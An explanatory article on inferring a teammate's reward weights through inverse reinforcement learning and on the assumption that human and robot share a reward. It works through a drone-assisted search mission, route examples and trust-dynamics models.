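# Inferring a teammate's reward weights from their choices, and the assumption that human and robot share one reward function

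## What are reward weights, and what does it mean for a person and a robot to share them?

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence use reward functions to describe what an agent wants, and they model the agent, human or machine, as choosing actions that make the number large. Most tasks involve several goals, so the function adds up a score for each one, and the reward weights set how much each score counts. For example, a delivery robot has to balance speed against the risk of knocking something over, and a person working next to it faces the same tradeoff but may weigh the two differently.

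Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses this model in reverse, to estimate the reward function that would explain what a person did. A robot can use the estimate to predict its teammate, to give better advice, or to change its own goals. It can also skip the estimate and assume the teammate's weights are the same as its own. This takes much less work, but the assumption is sometimes wrong.

### Features, weights and policies

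*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Each of these is a feature, a measurable aspect of an outcome that the reward function counts. Writing down the reward function requires putting a number on every feature. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could confidently do this for "driving well".

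With features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the reward in a situation $s$ is a weighted sum:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

The weighted sum is a fairly strong modelling assumption. It implies that one more unit of a feature always changes the reward by the same amount, so a second collision is as bad as the first. It also implies that only the proportions between the weights affect which outcome ranks highest, because doubling all the weights doesn't change the ranking.

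Actions rarely have certain outcomes. An action's expected reward is the average of the rewards it might bring, weighted by their probabilities. When one choice affects the next, the problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. Most versions add a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

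A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Its value is the total reward it brings on average. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value is a weighted sum of the average total amount of each feature under the policy, with the same weights.

### The search mission

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes a task with only two features, which is small enough to work through by hand. A person plays a soldier who searches a town, site by site, for armed gunmen. Before each site, a drone scans the building and reports the chance that a threat is inside. A robot then recommends either sending an armoured robot in first or going in without it. The person sees the drone's estimate and the recommendation, then decides.

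The armoured robot fully protects the person but takes time to arrive. Going in without it costs no extra time, and if a gunman is inside the person gets hurt. In the version for human participants, a mission has 40 sites, each deployment takes about 15 seconds, and each injury takes away 5 points of health. The robot also holds some prior information about the threats at all the sites, which the person does not see. (Two machines in this story could go by the name of robot. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, reserve the word for the adviser, so the vehicle always keeps its adjective.)

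The two features are health lost and time lost, and both are bad, so they enter with a minus sign:

$$R = -w \cdot (\text{health lost}) - (1-w)\cdot(\text{time lost}).$$

Here $w$ is the health weight, a number between 0 and 1. The weight on time is $1 - w$, so $w$ alone describes how a person trades health against time. The robot has its own health weight, which may differ from the person's.

In their simulations, Bhat and colleagues set the penalties for an injury and for a deployment at 10 each. From these values and the chance of a threat, $p$, we can work out what a person with a given health weight should do.

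- With the armoured robot, the person loses time for certain and no health. The expected reward is $-10(1-w)$.
- Without it, the person loses no time and gets hurt with probability $p$. The expected reward is $-10wp$.

The armoured robot is the better choice when $10wp$ is larger than $10(1-w)$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

For a person with a health weight of 0.7, the threshold is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so they should send the armoured robot whenever the drone reports a higher chance than that. At a weight of 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.25. At 0.5 it is 1, so the benefit of sending the armoured robot never outweighs the delay, and matches it only when the drone reports certainty. Below 0.5 the threshold exceeds 1, so the person should never send the armoured robot.

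Someone who weights health and time equally would walk in even when a gunman is almost certainly inside, because the simulation treats an injury and a delay as equally bad. If an injury carries a penalty of $H$ and a deployment a penalty of $T$, the person wants the armoured robot when the chance of a threat exceeds $(1-w)T/(wH)$. Doubling the injury penalty therefore lowers the threshold for a person with a weight of 0.5 to one half. A health weight is meaningful only together with the scale on which the task measures its features. To apply the figure of 0.43 to the human experiments, where the penalties are 5 points of health and 15 seconds, one must first decide how many seconds a point of health is worth.

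The same arithmetic works for whole policies. Suppose a cautious policy leads on average to 3 injuries and 10 deployments in a mission, and a bold one leads to 8 injuries and 2 deployments. Without discounting, the cautious policy is worth −51 and the bold one −62 to a person with a health weight of 0.7. To a person with a health weight of 0.5, they are worth −65 and −50, so this person prefers the bold policy. The two people rank the policies differently because they weight injuries and deployments differently, not because either is mistaken about the mission.

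The threshold applies to each site separately, which suits the person's choice at a single site better than the robot's planning, because a person disappointed by the robot's advice at one site may ignore it at the next. Bhat and colleagues handle this by using the person's level of trust as the state of the Markov decision process and the robot's recommendations as its actions. The robot then looks for recommendations that do well over the rest of the mission, which can differ from those the threshold alone would give.

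### Choices that are only mostly right

No real person applies a threshold like this without slips. They misjudge a percentage, get impatient, or press the wrong key. To allow for this, most work on reward learning assumes noisy-rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely. The probability that the person picks action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, E[R(a)])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\kappa\, E[R(a')])},$$

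where $E[R(a)]$ is the expected reward of the action by the person's own weights, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions. The number $\kappa$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\kappa = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\kappa$ grows the person picks the better option more and more reliably.

Suppose a person has a health weight of 0.7 and the drone reports a threat chance of 0.6 at a site. The expected reward is −3 with the armoured robot and −4.2 without it. With $\kappa = 1$, the value Bhat and colleagues gave their simulated people, the probability of choosing the armoured robot is $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-4.2})$, or about 77%. So this person still goes in unprotected nearly one time in four, even though their weights clearly favour protection. The probability of choosing the armoured robot falls to 54% if the threat chance is 0.45, just above the threshold,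 and rises to 97% if it is 0.95. Part of the model's appeal is that most errors occur where they lose the least expected reward.

In the simulations, the noisy-rational formula covers only the occasions when the person sets the advice aside and chooses for themselves. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to any set of options a person might choose from. They show that it can describe a demonstration, a comparison between two robot movements, a push on a robot's arm, or a decision to switch the robot off. They justify the formula by showing that, if a person's choices come on average within some fixed margin of the best reward, it is the probability distribution that fits this while assuming as little as possible about everything else. A wider margin gives a lower coefficient.

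According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), several research efforts with different motivations arrived at this model around 2007. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's comparisons between outputs, still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. It is a mathematically convenient convention, not a finding about people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an alternative, the random-utility model, in which people always choose the option that seems best to them but the values they attach to options vary randomly. Its more serious objection is that noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of the best choice. For example, a person who treats every reported threat below 0.5 as no threat always errs in the same direction,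 and no setting of $\kappa$ reproduces that.

### Three arrangements that all go by "shared reward"

Papers on human-robot teams often describe the partners as sharing a reward function. The phrase can refer to at least three arrangements, and its implications depend heavily on which one the writer means.

In some tasks, all the teammates share one reward function and know what it is. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a much-used example, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, move the soup to a dish and serve it, and every player then receives a reward of 20. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still uses this kind of design. All the actors in a team maximise one mission return,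 which adds up the value of the tasks they complete and subtracts penalties for tasks left waiting and for poor coordination. Partners in such tasks may still get in each other's way, but they already know what the others want.

In cooperative IRL, also called an assistance game, both partners again share one reward function, but only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game so that the robot receives the same reward as the person but starts with only a probability distribution over what the person might value. Sharing the reward is a rule of the game, so it cannot turn out to be false, and the robot has good reason to learn the function. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers often use this game to model value alignment, the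 problem of making a robot's behaviour match what people want.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, state that their search mission has no true reward function: the person and the robot each have their own, and the two may differ. One robot in their experiments, the non-learner, nevertheless makes the shared-reward assumption by treating the person's reward weights as equal to its own fixed weights. Unlike the rules of a game, this assumption is a claim about a particular person, so that person's behaviour can be evidence against it.

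A designer can wrongly assume that the human and robot share a known reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so making onion soup is the best strategy under the game's reward. A human player who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes. The artificial partner, which learned to cooperate with policies that cook only onion soup, spoils the human's tomato soup. Both players receive the same points, but the points don't account for the human's dislike of onions.

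### Equal weights, and the duty to serve them

The shared-reward assumption is the factual claim that the robot's weights equal the person's. It is easy to confuse with the moral or practical recommendation, often made with it, that the robot ought to serve the person's weights, whatever they are.

Evidence about the person bears on the factual claim, which does not need to hold exactly in the search mission. Under the single-site rule, two agents with health weights of 0.7 and 0.8 prefer different actions only at sites where the chance of a threat is between 0.25 and 0.43. But even a perfect measurement of someone's health weight would not settle the normative claim that a robot should act on it. Bhat and colleagues note at the end of their 2024 study that adopting the person's weights may well raise the person's own reward, but nobody knows whether those weights are the best ones for the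 team's task. For example, a very cautious searcher might protect every life but run out of time.

Serving a person's weights also differs from copying them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers a strong desire for coffee. The robot should want the person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. This difficulty mostly disappears in the search mission, because "health lost" refers to the soldier's health no matter whose reward function includes it, so a robot that copies the person's weights still values the soldier's health rather than its own.

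A robot may sometimes serve a person better when the factual claim is false and its preferences differ from theirs. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) models an assistant that narrows down a set of items for a person, who then makes a noisy choice among them. An assistant that ranks the items differently from the person may leave out some they would have liked. But it may also make different mistakes from the person's own, which the person can more easily correct. Under some conditions the gain is larger than the loss, by the person's own standard.

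## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover weights from behaviour?

Four methods published between 2000 and 2008 laid the groundwork for IRL, and a small example shows how their answers differ.

Suppose the searcher has to cross the town and can take any of three routes. Each route costs some health and some time, in penalty points:

| Route | Health lost | Time lost | Reward at health weight $w$ |
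|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 1 | 6 | $-(6-5w)$ |
| Middle route | 2 | 3 | $-(3-w)$ |
| Short cut | 5 | 1 | $-(1+4w)$ |

The robot sees which routes the person takes and has to estimate $w$.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the person behaves optimally and find every reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Suppose the searcher always takes the middle route. It is at least as good as the long way round when the health weight $w$ is at most 0.75, and at least as good as the short cut when $w$ is at least 0.4, so any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.75 would make the searcher's choice optimal.

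In a task with many steps, the comparison has to include later rewards. Call the person's action in every state $a_1$. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for the states, $P_a$ the table of probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The value of carrying on with $a_1$ is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The person's policy is optimal if they could never gain by switching to another action $a$ for one step and then going back to $a_1$:

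$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives this condition from the standard definition of an optimal policy. The reward in the current state drops out because, in this version, it doesn't depend on the action.

An all-zero $R$ always satisfies the inequality because it makes every policy equally good, and therefore optimal. In the route example, the weights must add up to 1, which rules out all zeros but still leaves the whole range from 0.4 to 0.75.

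To pick one answer, Ng and Russell look for the reward function that most clearly separates the person's policy from the alternatives. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they maximise the margin, which is the difference in value between the person's action and the next best action, minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards. The penalty pushes most rewards to zero and so favours simple explanations. A cap on each reward stops the margin from growing without limit. The problem is linear in $R$, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the answer quickly.

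In the route example, the middle route beats the long way round by $3-4w$ and the short cut by $5w-2$. The smaller of these two margins is largest when they are equal, at $w = 5/9$, or about 0.56.

That number depends heavily on the margin rule. A searcher with a health weight of 0.42 would also take the middle route every time. And if someone closed the short cut, the margin would be largest at $w=0$, so the robot would conclude that the searcher doesn't care about health at all, even though the searcher would still take the same route.

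People also do not always behave optimally. Suppose that over ten trips the searcher takes the middle route six times, the long way round three times and the short cut once. No single health weight makes all three routes optimal. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

### Matching what the person achieves

Abbeel and Ng avoid having to choose among the possible weights. They want a robot that does as well as the person, and for that it's enough to copy the person's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature. Over the ten trips, the searcher loses on average 2.0 points of health and 3.7 of time. Write these averages as $\mu_E$ and those of the robot's policy as $\mu(\pi)$. Since a policy's value is the weighted sum of its feature expectations,

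$$|w\cdot\mu_E - w\cdot\mu(\pi)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|.$$

If the two sets of averages are within $\epsilon$ of each other, and the weights are scaled to length 1 or less, the robot earns a reward within $\epsilon$ of the person's. This holds whatever the person's weights are, so the robot doesn't need to know them.

The algorithm builds up a set of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
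2. Find the weights by which the person outperforms every policy in the set by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

At the end, the robot can mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its averages close to the person's. A simpler version replaces step 2 with a projection. It keeps one mixture of the policies found so far and sets the new weights to the person's averages minus the mixture's averages.

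The projection version starts from the long way round and goes through these rounds on the searcher's ten trips. The weights here multiply the amounts lost, so a negative weight is a penalty.

| Round | Weight on health lost | Weight on time lost | Best route for these weights | Distance from the person's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −2.30 | Short cut | 2.51 |
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.41 | Middle route | 0.66 |
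| 3 | −0.27 | +0.12 | Long way round | 0.29 |

The distance shrinks every round, even though the weights reward injuries in round 1 and delay in round 3. By the end of round 2 the set contains all three routes, and a mixture of 60% middle, 30% long and 10% short reproduces the searcher's averages exactly. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward function.

Their driving experiment shows that the learned weights can differ greatly from the driver's priorities even when the driving looks right. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm produced a controller that visibly imitated each one. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all, then preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road. The learned weights penalise collisions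 (−0.077) and favour the right lane (0.032). But the weights for the middle lane (0.0078) and the left lane (0.0077) are almost equal, and the penalty for driving off the road is much smaller on the right (−0.0035) than on the left (−0.044). The researchers chose each controller by inspecting the candidates, so the experiment demonstrates the algorithm more than it measures its performance.

Matching a person's performance may be enough for a robot that takes over their task, but an adviser has to predict what the person will choose at the next site, where the odds are different. If the town gains a new bridge, a robot with good estimates of the weights could predict whether the searcher would use it, but it couldn't predict this from the mixture of old routes.

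### A probability for every route

Feature matching also leaves a choice open. With three routes and two features, only one mixture gives the right averages, but a fourth route would usually allow infinitely many. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The idea is to match the observed averages and assume no further preference among the routes. When actions have certain outcomes, the resulting probability of a path $\zeta$ is

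$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'})},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along the path and $\theta$ contains the weights. This is noisy-rational choice applied to whole paths. The rationality coefficient has no symbol of its own because it is part of the scale of $\theta$: a more reliable person has the same proportions between the weights but larger numbers.

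The best-fitting weights are those that make the observed paths most probable. A computer can find them by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient,

$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta,$$

which is the observed average of each feature minus the average the model currently predicts. If people lose less health than the model predicts, the weight on health lost goes down, which means a stiffer penalty. When the two averages agree, the gradient is zero and the search stops. This brings back Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, because the averages match. For tasks with certain outcomes, the search also can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

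For the ten trips, the search starts with both weights at zero. The model then gives each route a probability of one third and predicts averages of 2.67 for health lost and 3.33 for time lost. The observed averages are 2.0 and 3.7, so the gradient is −0.67 for health and +0.37 for time. The first step therefore penalises lost health and rewards lost time. But as the health penalty grows, the model predicts too many trips the long way round. The predicted time rises above 3.7, which pushes the weight on time down until it is negative too. The search ends at −0.97 for health and −0.55 for time. Rescaling the sizes of these weights to add up to 1 gives a health weight of 0.64 and a rationality coefficient of 1.52.

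These weights reproduce the 60/30/10 split exactly, but two adjustable numbers can fit any split among these three routes, as long as the searcher takes each at least once. The fit is therefore no evidence that the searcher chooses this way. To test that, the model has to predict choices that weren't used to fit it.

Ziebart and colleagues ran such a test with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected location data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of these as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest and predicted the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Listing every possible path is impractical at this size, so their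 algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often a driver following those probabilities would use each road.

The route that the maximum-entropy model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.7% for the best competing IRL method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The differences were statistically significant, but the gain over the competing method is about one percentage point. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route comes from learning any weights at all.

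That competing method applied the exponential formula to each turn instead of to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. The turn-by-turn model gives the third route a probability of 50% and the two that share a turn 25% each, because of where the roads fork. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In a one-off choice, such as whether to send the armoured robot into a single building, the two models are the same.

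### A distribution over the weights

Maximum-entropy IRL returns the single set of weights that best fits the behaviour, without estimating how uncertain those weights are. If the searcher has made only one trip, by the middle route, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, and the method ends up describing a person who never makes mistakes. A penalty on large weights prevents this, but the method still returns only one set. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), published a year before the maximum-entropy paper, describes a method that instead assigns a probability to every possible reward function.

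It has three parts. The prior is the distribution over reward functions before any observation. The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if a given reward function were the true one:

$$P(\text{actions}\mid R) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\Big).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ is the rationality coefficient. Strictly, each action's probability must also be divided by the total over all available actions, as in the noisy-rational formula. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after the observations. The formula treats each action as separate evidence, which requires the person's policy to stay fixed, and a teammate who is still learning the task breaks that assumption.

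With a single health weight, the calculation fits in a table. This example uses five candidate values for the weight, each with a prior probability of 20%, and a rationality coefficient of 1.

| Candidate health weight | Chance of taking the middle route | Posterior after one trip, by the middle route | Posterior after all ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 19% | 0.2% |
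| 0.5 | 51% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 26% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 18% | 8% |

After one trip, the posterior mean is 0.55, close to the 0.56 from the margin rule, but the standard deviation has only fallen from 0.28 to 0.25. After ten trips, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.11. This mean is slightly higher than the maximum-entropy answer of 0.64, mostly because the rationality coefficient is fixed at 1 instead of being fitted.

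A table like this becomes impossible when every state has its own unknown reward. Ramachandran and Amir instead use a sampling algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and its optimal policy, then repeatedly proposes a slightly different reward function. It always moves to the proposal if it is more probable given the evidence, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. Over many steps, it visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited reward functions approximates the posterior mean. Each step requires the optimal policy for the proposed reward function. To save work, PolicyWalk updates the previous policy instead of solving the task from scratch.

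The mean is the estimate of the reward function that minimises the expected squared error. If the robot has to commit to one policy, the best policy for the mean is also the best on average. This is because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the possible reward functions equals its value under the mean reward function.

However, the posterior mean doesn't reveal whether the evidence is split between very different weights. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The mean is 0.6, so the robot picks the middle route, which is best at that weight. A searcher with a weight of 0.3 would prefer the short cut, and one with 0.9 would go the long way round, so neither would choose the robot's route. The middle route is still a sensible compromise, since each of the other two risks a worse mistake. But the robot can do better if it can wait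 or ask a question, and it can use the spread of the posterior to judge when that is worthwhile.

Ramachandran and Amir also show that when the whole policy is known and optimal, Ng and Russell's margin method gives the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and the resulting policies were better. The demonstrators were deliberately imperfect. Some had stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Because the demonstrators were programs, the results don't show how well the likelihood describes people.

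### One person instead of an average

The taxi study estimated one set of weights for all 25 drivers. Ziebart and colleagues suggest that a system could personalise route advice by observing a single user, but their results are for the shared weights. A robot with a new teammate must estimate that person's weights from far less data.

The theoretical guarantees are little help here. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with $k$ features, a number of demonstrations equal to

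$$\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

is enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the person's performance with probability $1-\delta$. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a shortfall of at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure. In their grid-world simulations a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance, and each driving style took only one. But those experiments test how well the robot performs, and good performance can come with the wrong weights.

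Data from other people can supply some of the missing information through the prior. Suppose earlier searchers mostly had health weights around 0.7, so the robot gives the five candidates prior probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 20%. After one trip by the middle route, the posterior mean is 0.64, compared with 0.55 from the uniform prior. After all ten trips, the means are 0.68 and 0.67 respectively. The informed prior matters most in the first few observations, when the robot has little other data. It helps if the new person resembles the earlier ones, but if they don't, the robot takes longer to find the correct weights.

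Another option is to sort people into a few types and work out which type a new teammate belongs to. Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built such a system for people and robots who take turns on a manufacturing task, described in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015). *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014), an earlier version of the work, explains that using types avoids having to learn a new model for every user, which can be tedious and slow. The 2015 study adds that methods without a fixed set of types need a lot of data to learn a good model.

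The system learns the types from unlabelled recordings of human and robot action sequences, in which the person also specified what the robot should do. Each type has a table of the probability of each action given the previous one. The algorithm starts with random tables, assigns each sequence to the table that makes it most probable, recalculates each table from its assigned sequences, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The researchers choose the number of types by adding more until another one no longer makes the groups noticeably tighter.

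They then estimate a reward function for each type with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The algorithm returns a mixture of policies, each computed from different weights, so they keep the reward function that produced the policy with the largest share. In the route example, the middle route has the largest share, 60%, and comes from the round 2 weights, which rescale to a health weight of 0.56. That is a reasonable estimate, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that it matches the person's own weight.

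When a new person arrives, the robot treats their type as a hidden part of the state. It can see how far the task has progressed, but not the person's type, so it uses their actions to update the probability of each type. Its policy maximises the expected reward given those probabilities, so it can act sensibly before it is certain of the type.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the system with 30 participants. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when they used the system than when they specified the robot's actions themselves. The system also made the team significantly more efficient in trials where participants had trouble working out which robot actions would complete the task. The robot was also more responsive to people's actions than one using an expert's hand-written reward function. All three differences had p-values below 0.01. The efficiency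 result is the most informative about teamwork, but it applies only to the trials where giving instructions was hard. The three measures don't show whether the estimated weights matched what each participant valued.

Modelling people as types works to the extent that they fall into a few groups. Suppose a robot knows only two types of searcher, with health weights of 0.3 and 0.8. A searcher with a weight of 0.55 wants the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is above 0.82. A searcher of the first type never wants it, and one of the second type wants it when the chance is above 0.25. More observations can make the robot surer of one type or the other, but they can't lead it to a weight of 0.55. The robot can avoid this problem by keeping a distribution over all weights between 0 and 1, which is practical in the search mission because there is only one number to estimate.

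### The methods in current work

University courses still teach the two oldest methods, as Oh's slides do. Recent research makes more direct use of the exponential model of choice and the Bayesian update, and much of the work on Bayesian IRL has focused on making it faster. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, a successor to PolicyWalk that samples the values of actions and computes the rewards from them. This takes less computation than going from rewards to values, which requires solving the whole task.

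*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) adapts the Bayesian approach to assistive robots, where every observation requires a person's time and effort. The user tries one robot setting after another and says which of the last two they preferred. The likelihood is the noisy-rational formula for two options, and the robot estimates the rationality coefficient along with the rewards.

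They make two other large changes to the 2007 method. First, they replace the weighted sum of features, which they note most Bayesian reward models still use, with a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth curves. An extra unit of effort can then matter more when the user is already tired. Second, they find the peak of the posterior and fit a bell-shaped distribution around it, which is much quicker to compute than a long random walk through possible rewards.

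The robot uses the posterior's spread to decide which setting the user should try next, and its mean to choose the final setting. The robot also has to learn how each setting affects that particular user's body, which the older methods would have assumed was known.

Park and Collins report that this worked across a range of conditions, including noisy answers and users who gradually adapted to the robot. However, they tested it on 30 simulated users, whose preferences by default came from the same family of smooth curves that the method assumes. Real users' preferences may fit those curves less closely.

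## How does a robot learn from a teammate who accepts or rejects its advice?

A robot that gives advice influences the choices it is trying to learn from. If it recommends sending in the armoured robot and the searcher does so, the searcher may care a lot about health, or may just trust the advice. To learn anything from this choice, the robot needs an estimate of the searcher's trust and a model of how that trust affects their choices.

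Bhat and colleagues model the robot's decisions as a Markov decision process, which they call trust-aware because its state is the person's trust. The process needs a rule for how trust changes after each site, a trust-behaviour model that gives the probability that the person will accept or reject a recommendation, and the robot's own reward function.

### How trust rises and falls

The rule for trust comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They represent trust as a number $t$ between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on that interval with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Good experiences with the robot add to $\alpha$ and bad ones add to $\beta$:

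$$(\alpha,\beta) \rightarrow \begin{cases}(\alpha+v^s,\ \beta) & \text{after a success,}\\ (\alpha,\ \beta+v^f) & \text{after a failure.}\end{cases}$$

The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each person has their own starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and their own step sizes $v^s$ and $v^f$.

Suppose a person starts with $\alpha=\beta=100$ and has step sizes of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Their trust starts at 0.5. One success raises it to 0.55, while one failure lowers it to 0.40. Earlier experiments had found that failures usually affect trust more than successes, and the larger step for failures reproduces this. Trust also becomes harder to move as experience builds up: at $\alpha=\beta=1000$, a success raises it only to 0.505. If the robot succeeds at a constant rate $r$, trust eventually settles at

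$$\frac{r v^s}{r v^s+(1-r)v^f}.$$

With these step sizes, a robot that succeeds four times out of five ends up with a trust of 0.62, well below its success rate.

The robot fits the four personal numbers to the person's reports of trust. In Guo and Yang's version, a new person reports their trust after every task in a training session, and afterwards only when they choose to. The robot combines these reports with a prior built from people who worked with it earlier. Guo and Yang tested the method on data from 39 people who monitored four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The typical prediction error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than the errors of the existing methods they compared it with.

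In that task, anyone could check whether the drones had detected a threat correctly. Success is harder to define for a recommendation that trades health against time, because good advice for a cautious person may be bad advice for someone in a hurry. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a recommendation as a success if following it would have brought more reward at that site than doing the opposite. In the later version, Bhat and colleagues calculate the reward with the person's own weights and count a tie as a success.

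The comparison uses what was actually in the building, not the drone's estimate. The person learns after each search whether there was a gunman, so they can judge the advice even if they ignored it. With penalties of 10 for an injury and 10 for a deployment, the person's rewards are:

| | Gunman inside | No gunman |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured robot | $-10(1-w)$ | $-10(1-w)$ |
| No armoured robot | $-10w$ | 0 |

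For a person with a health weight between 0.5 and 1, advice to send the armoured robot succeeds if there is a gunman inside, and advice to go in unprotected succeeds if there isn't. For someone with a weight below 0.5, advice to go in unprotected always succeeds and advice to send the robot always fails, even when there is a gunman. The same recommendation can therefore raise one person's trust and lower another's, even when both find the same thing inside.

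Judging advice by its outcome also penalises sensible caution. A person with a health weight of 0.9 should want the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat is above 0.11. If the chance is 0.3, the robot is right to recommend it, but seven times out of ten there is no threat and the recommendation counts as a failure. Bhat and colleagues saw this effect in simulations where both partners cared far more about health than time. Trust was generally very low even though the partners' weights agreed.

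The reward-based rule predicts trust fairly well, but better for some people than for others. In the 2022 study, 45 participants each searched 100 houses and rated their trust after every one. The model's typical error was 0.127. Bhat and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups. The model predicted trust well for the groups with generally high and generally low trust, but the trust of the third group, which they call oscillators, changed too quickly for the model to predict well. For an oscillator, the robot's value of $t$ is a rough guess, so everything it calculates from that value is less reliable.

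### How trust affects the response to advice

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares two models of distrustful people in simulation. It uses a similar search mission, with heavy protective gear in place of the armoured robot. A person who doesn't follow the robot's advice makes their own decision in the disuse model, but does the opposite of what the robot recommended in the reverse-psychology model.

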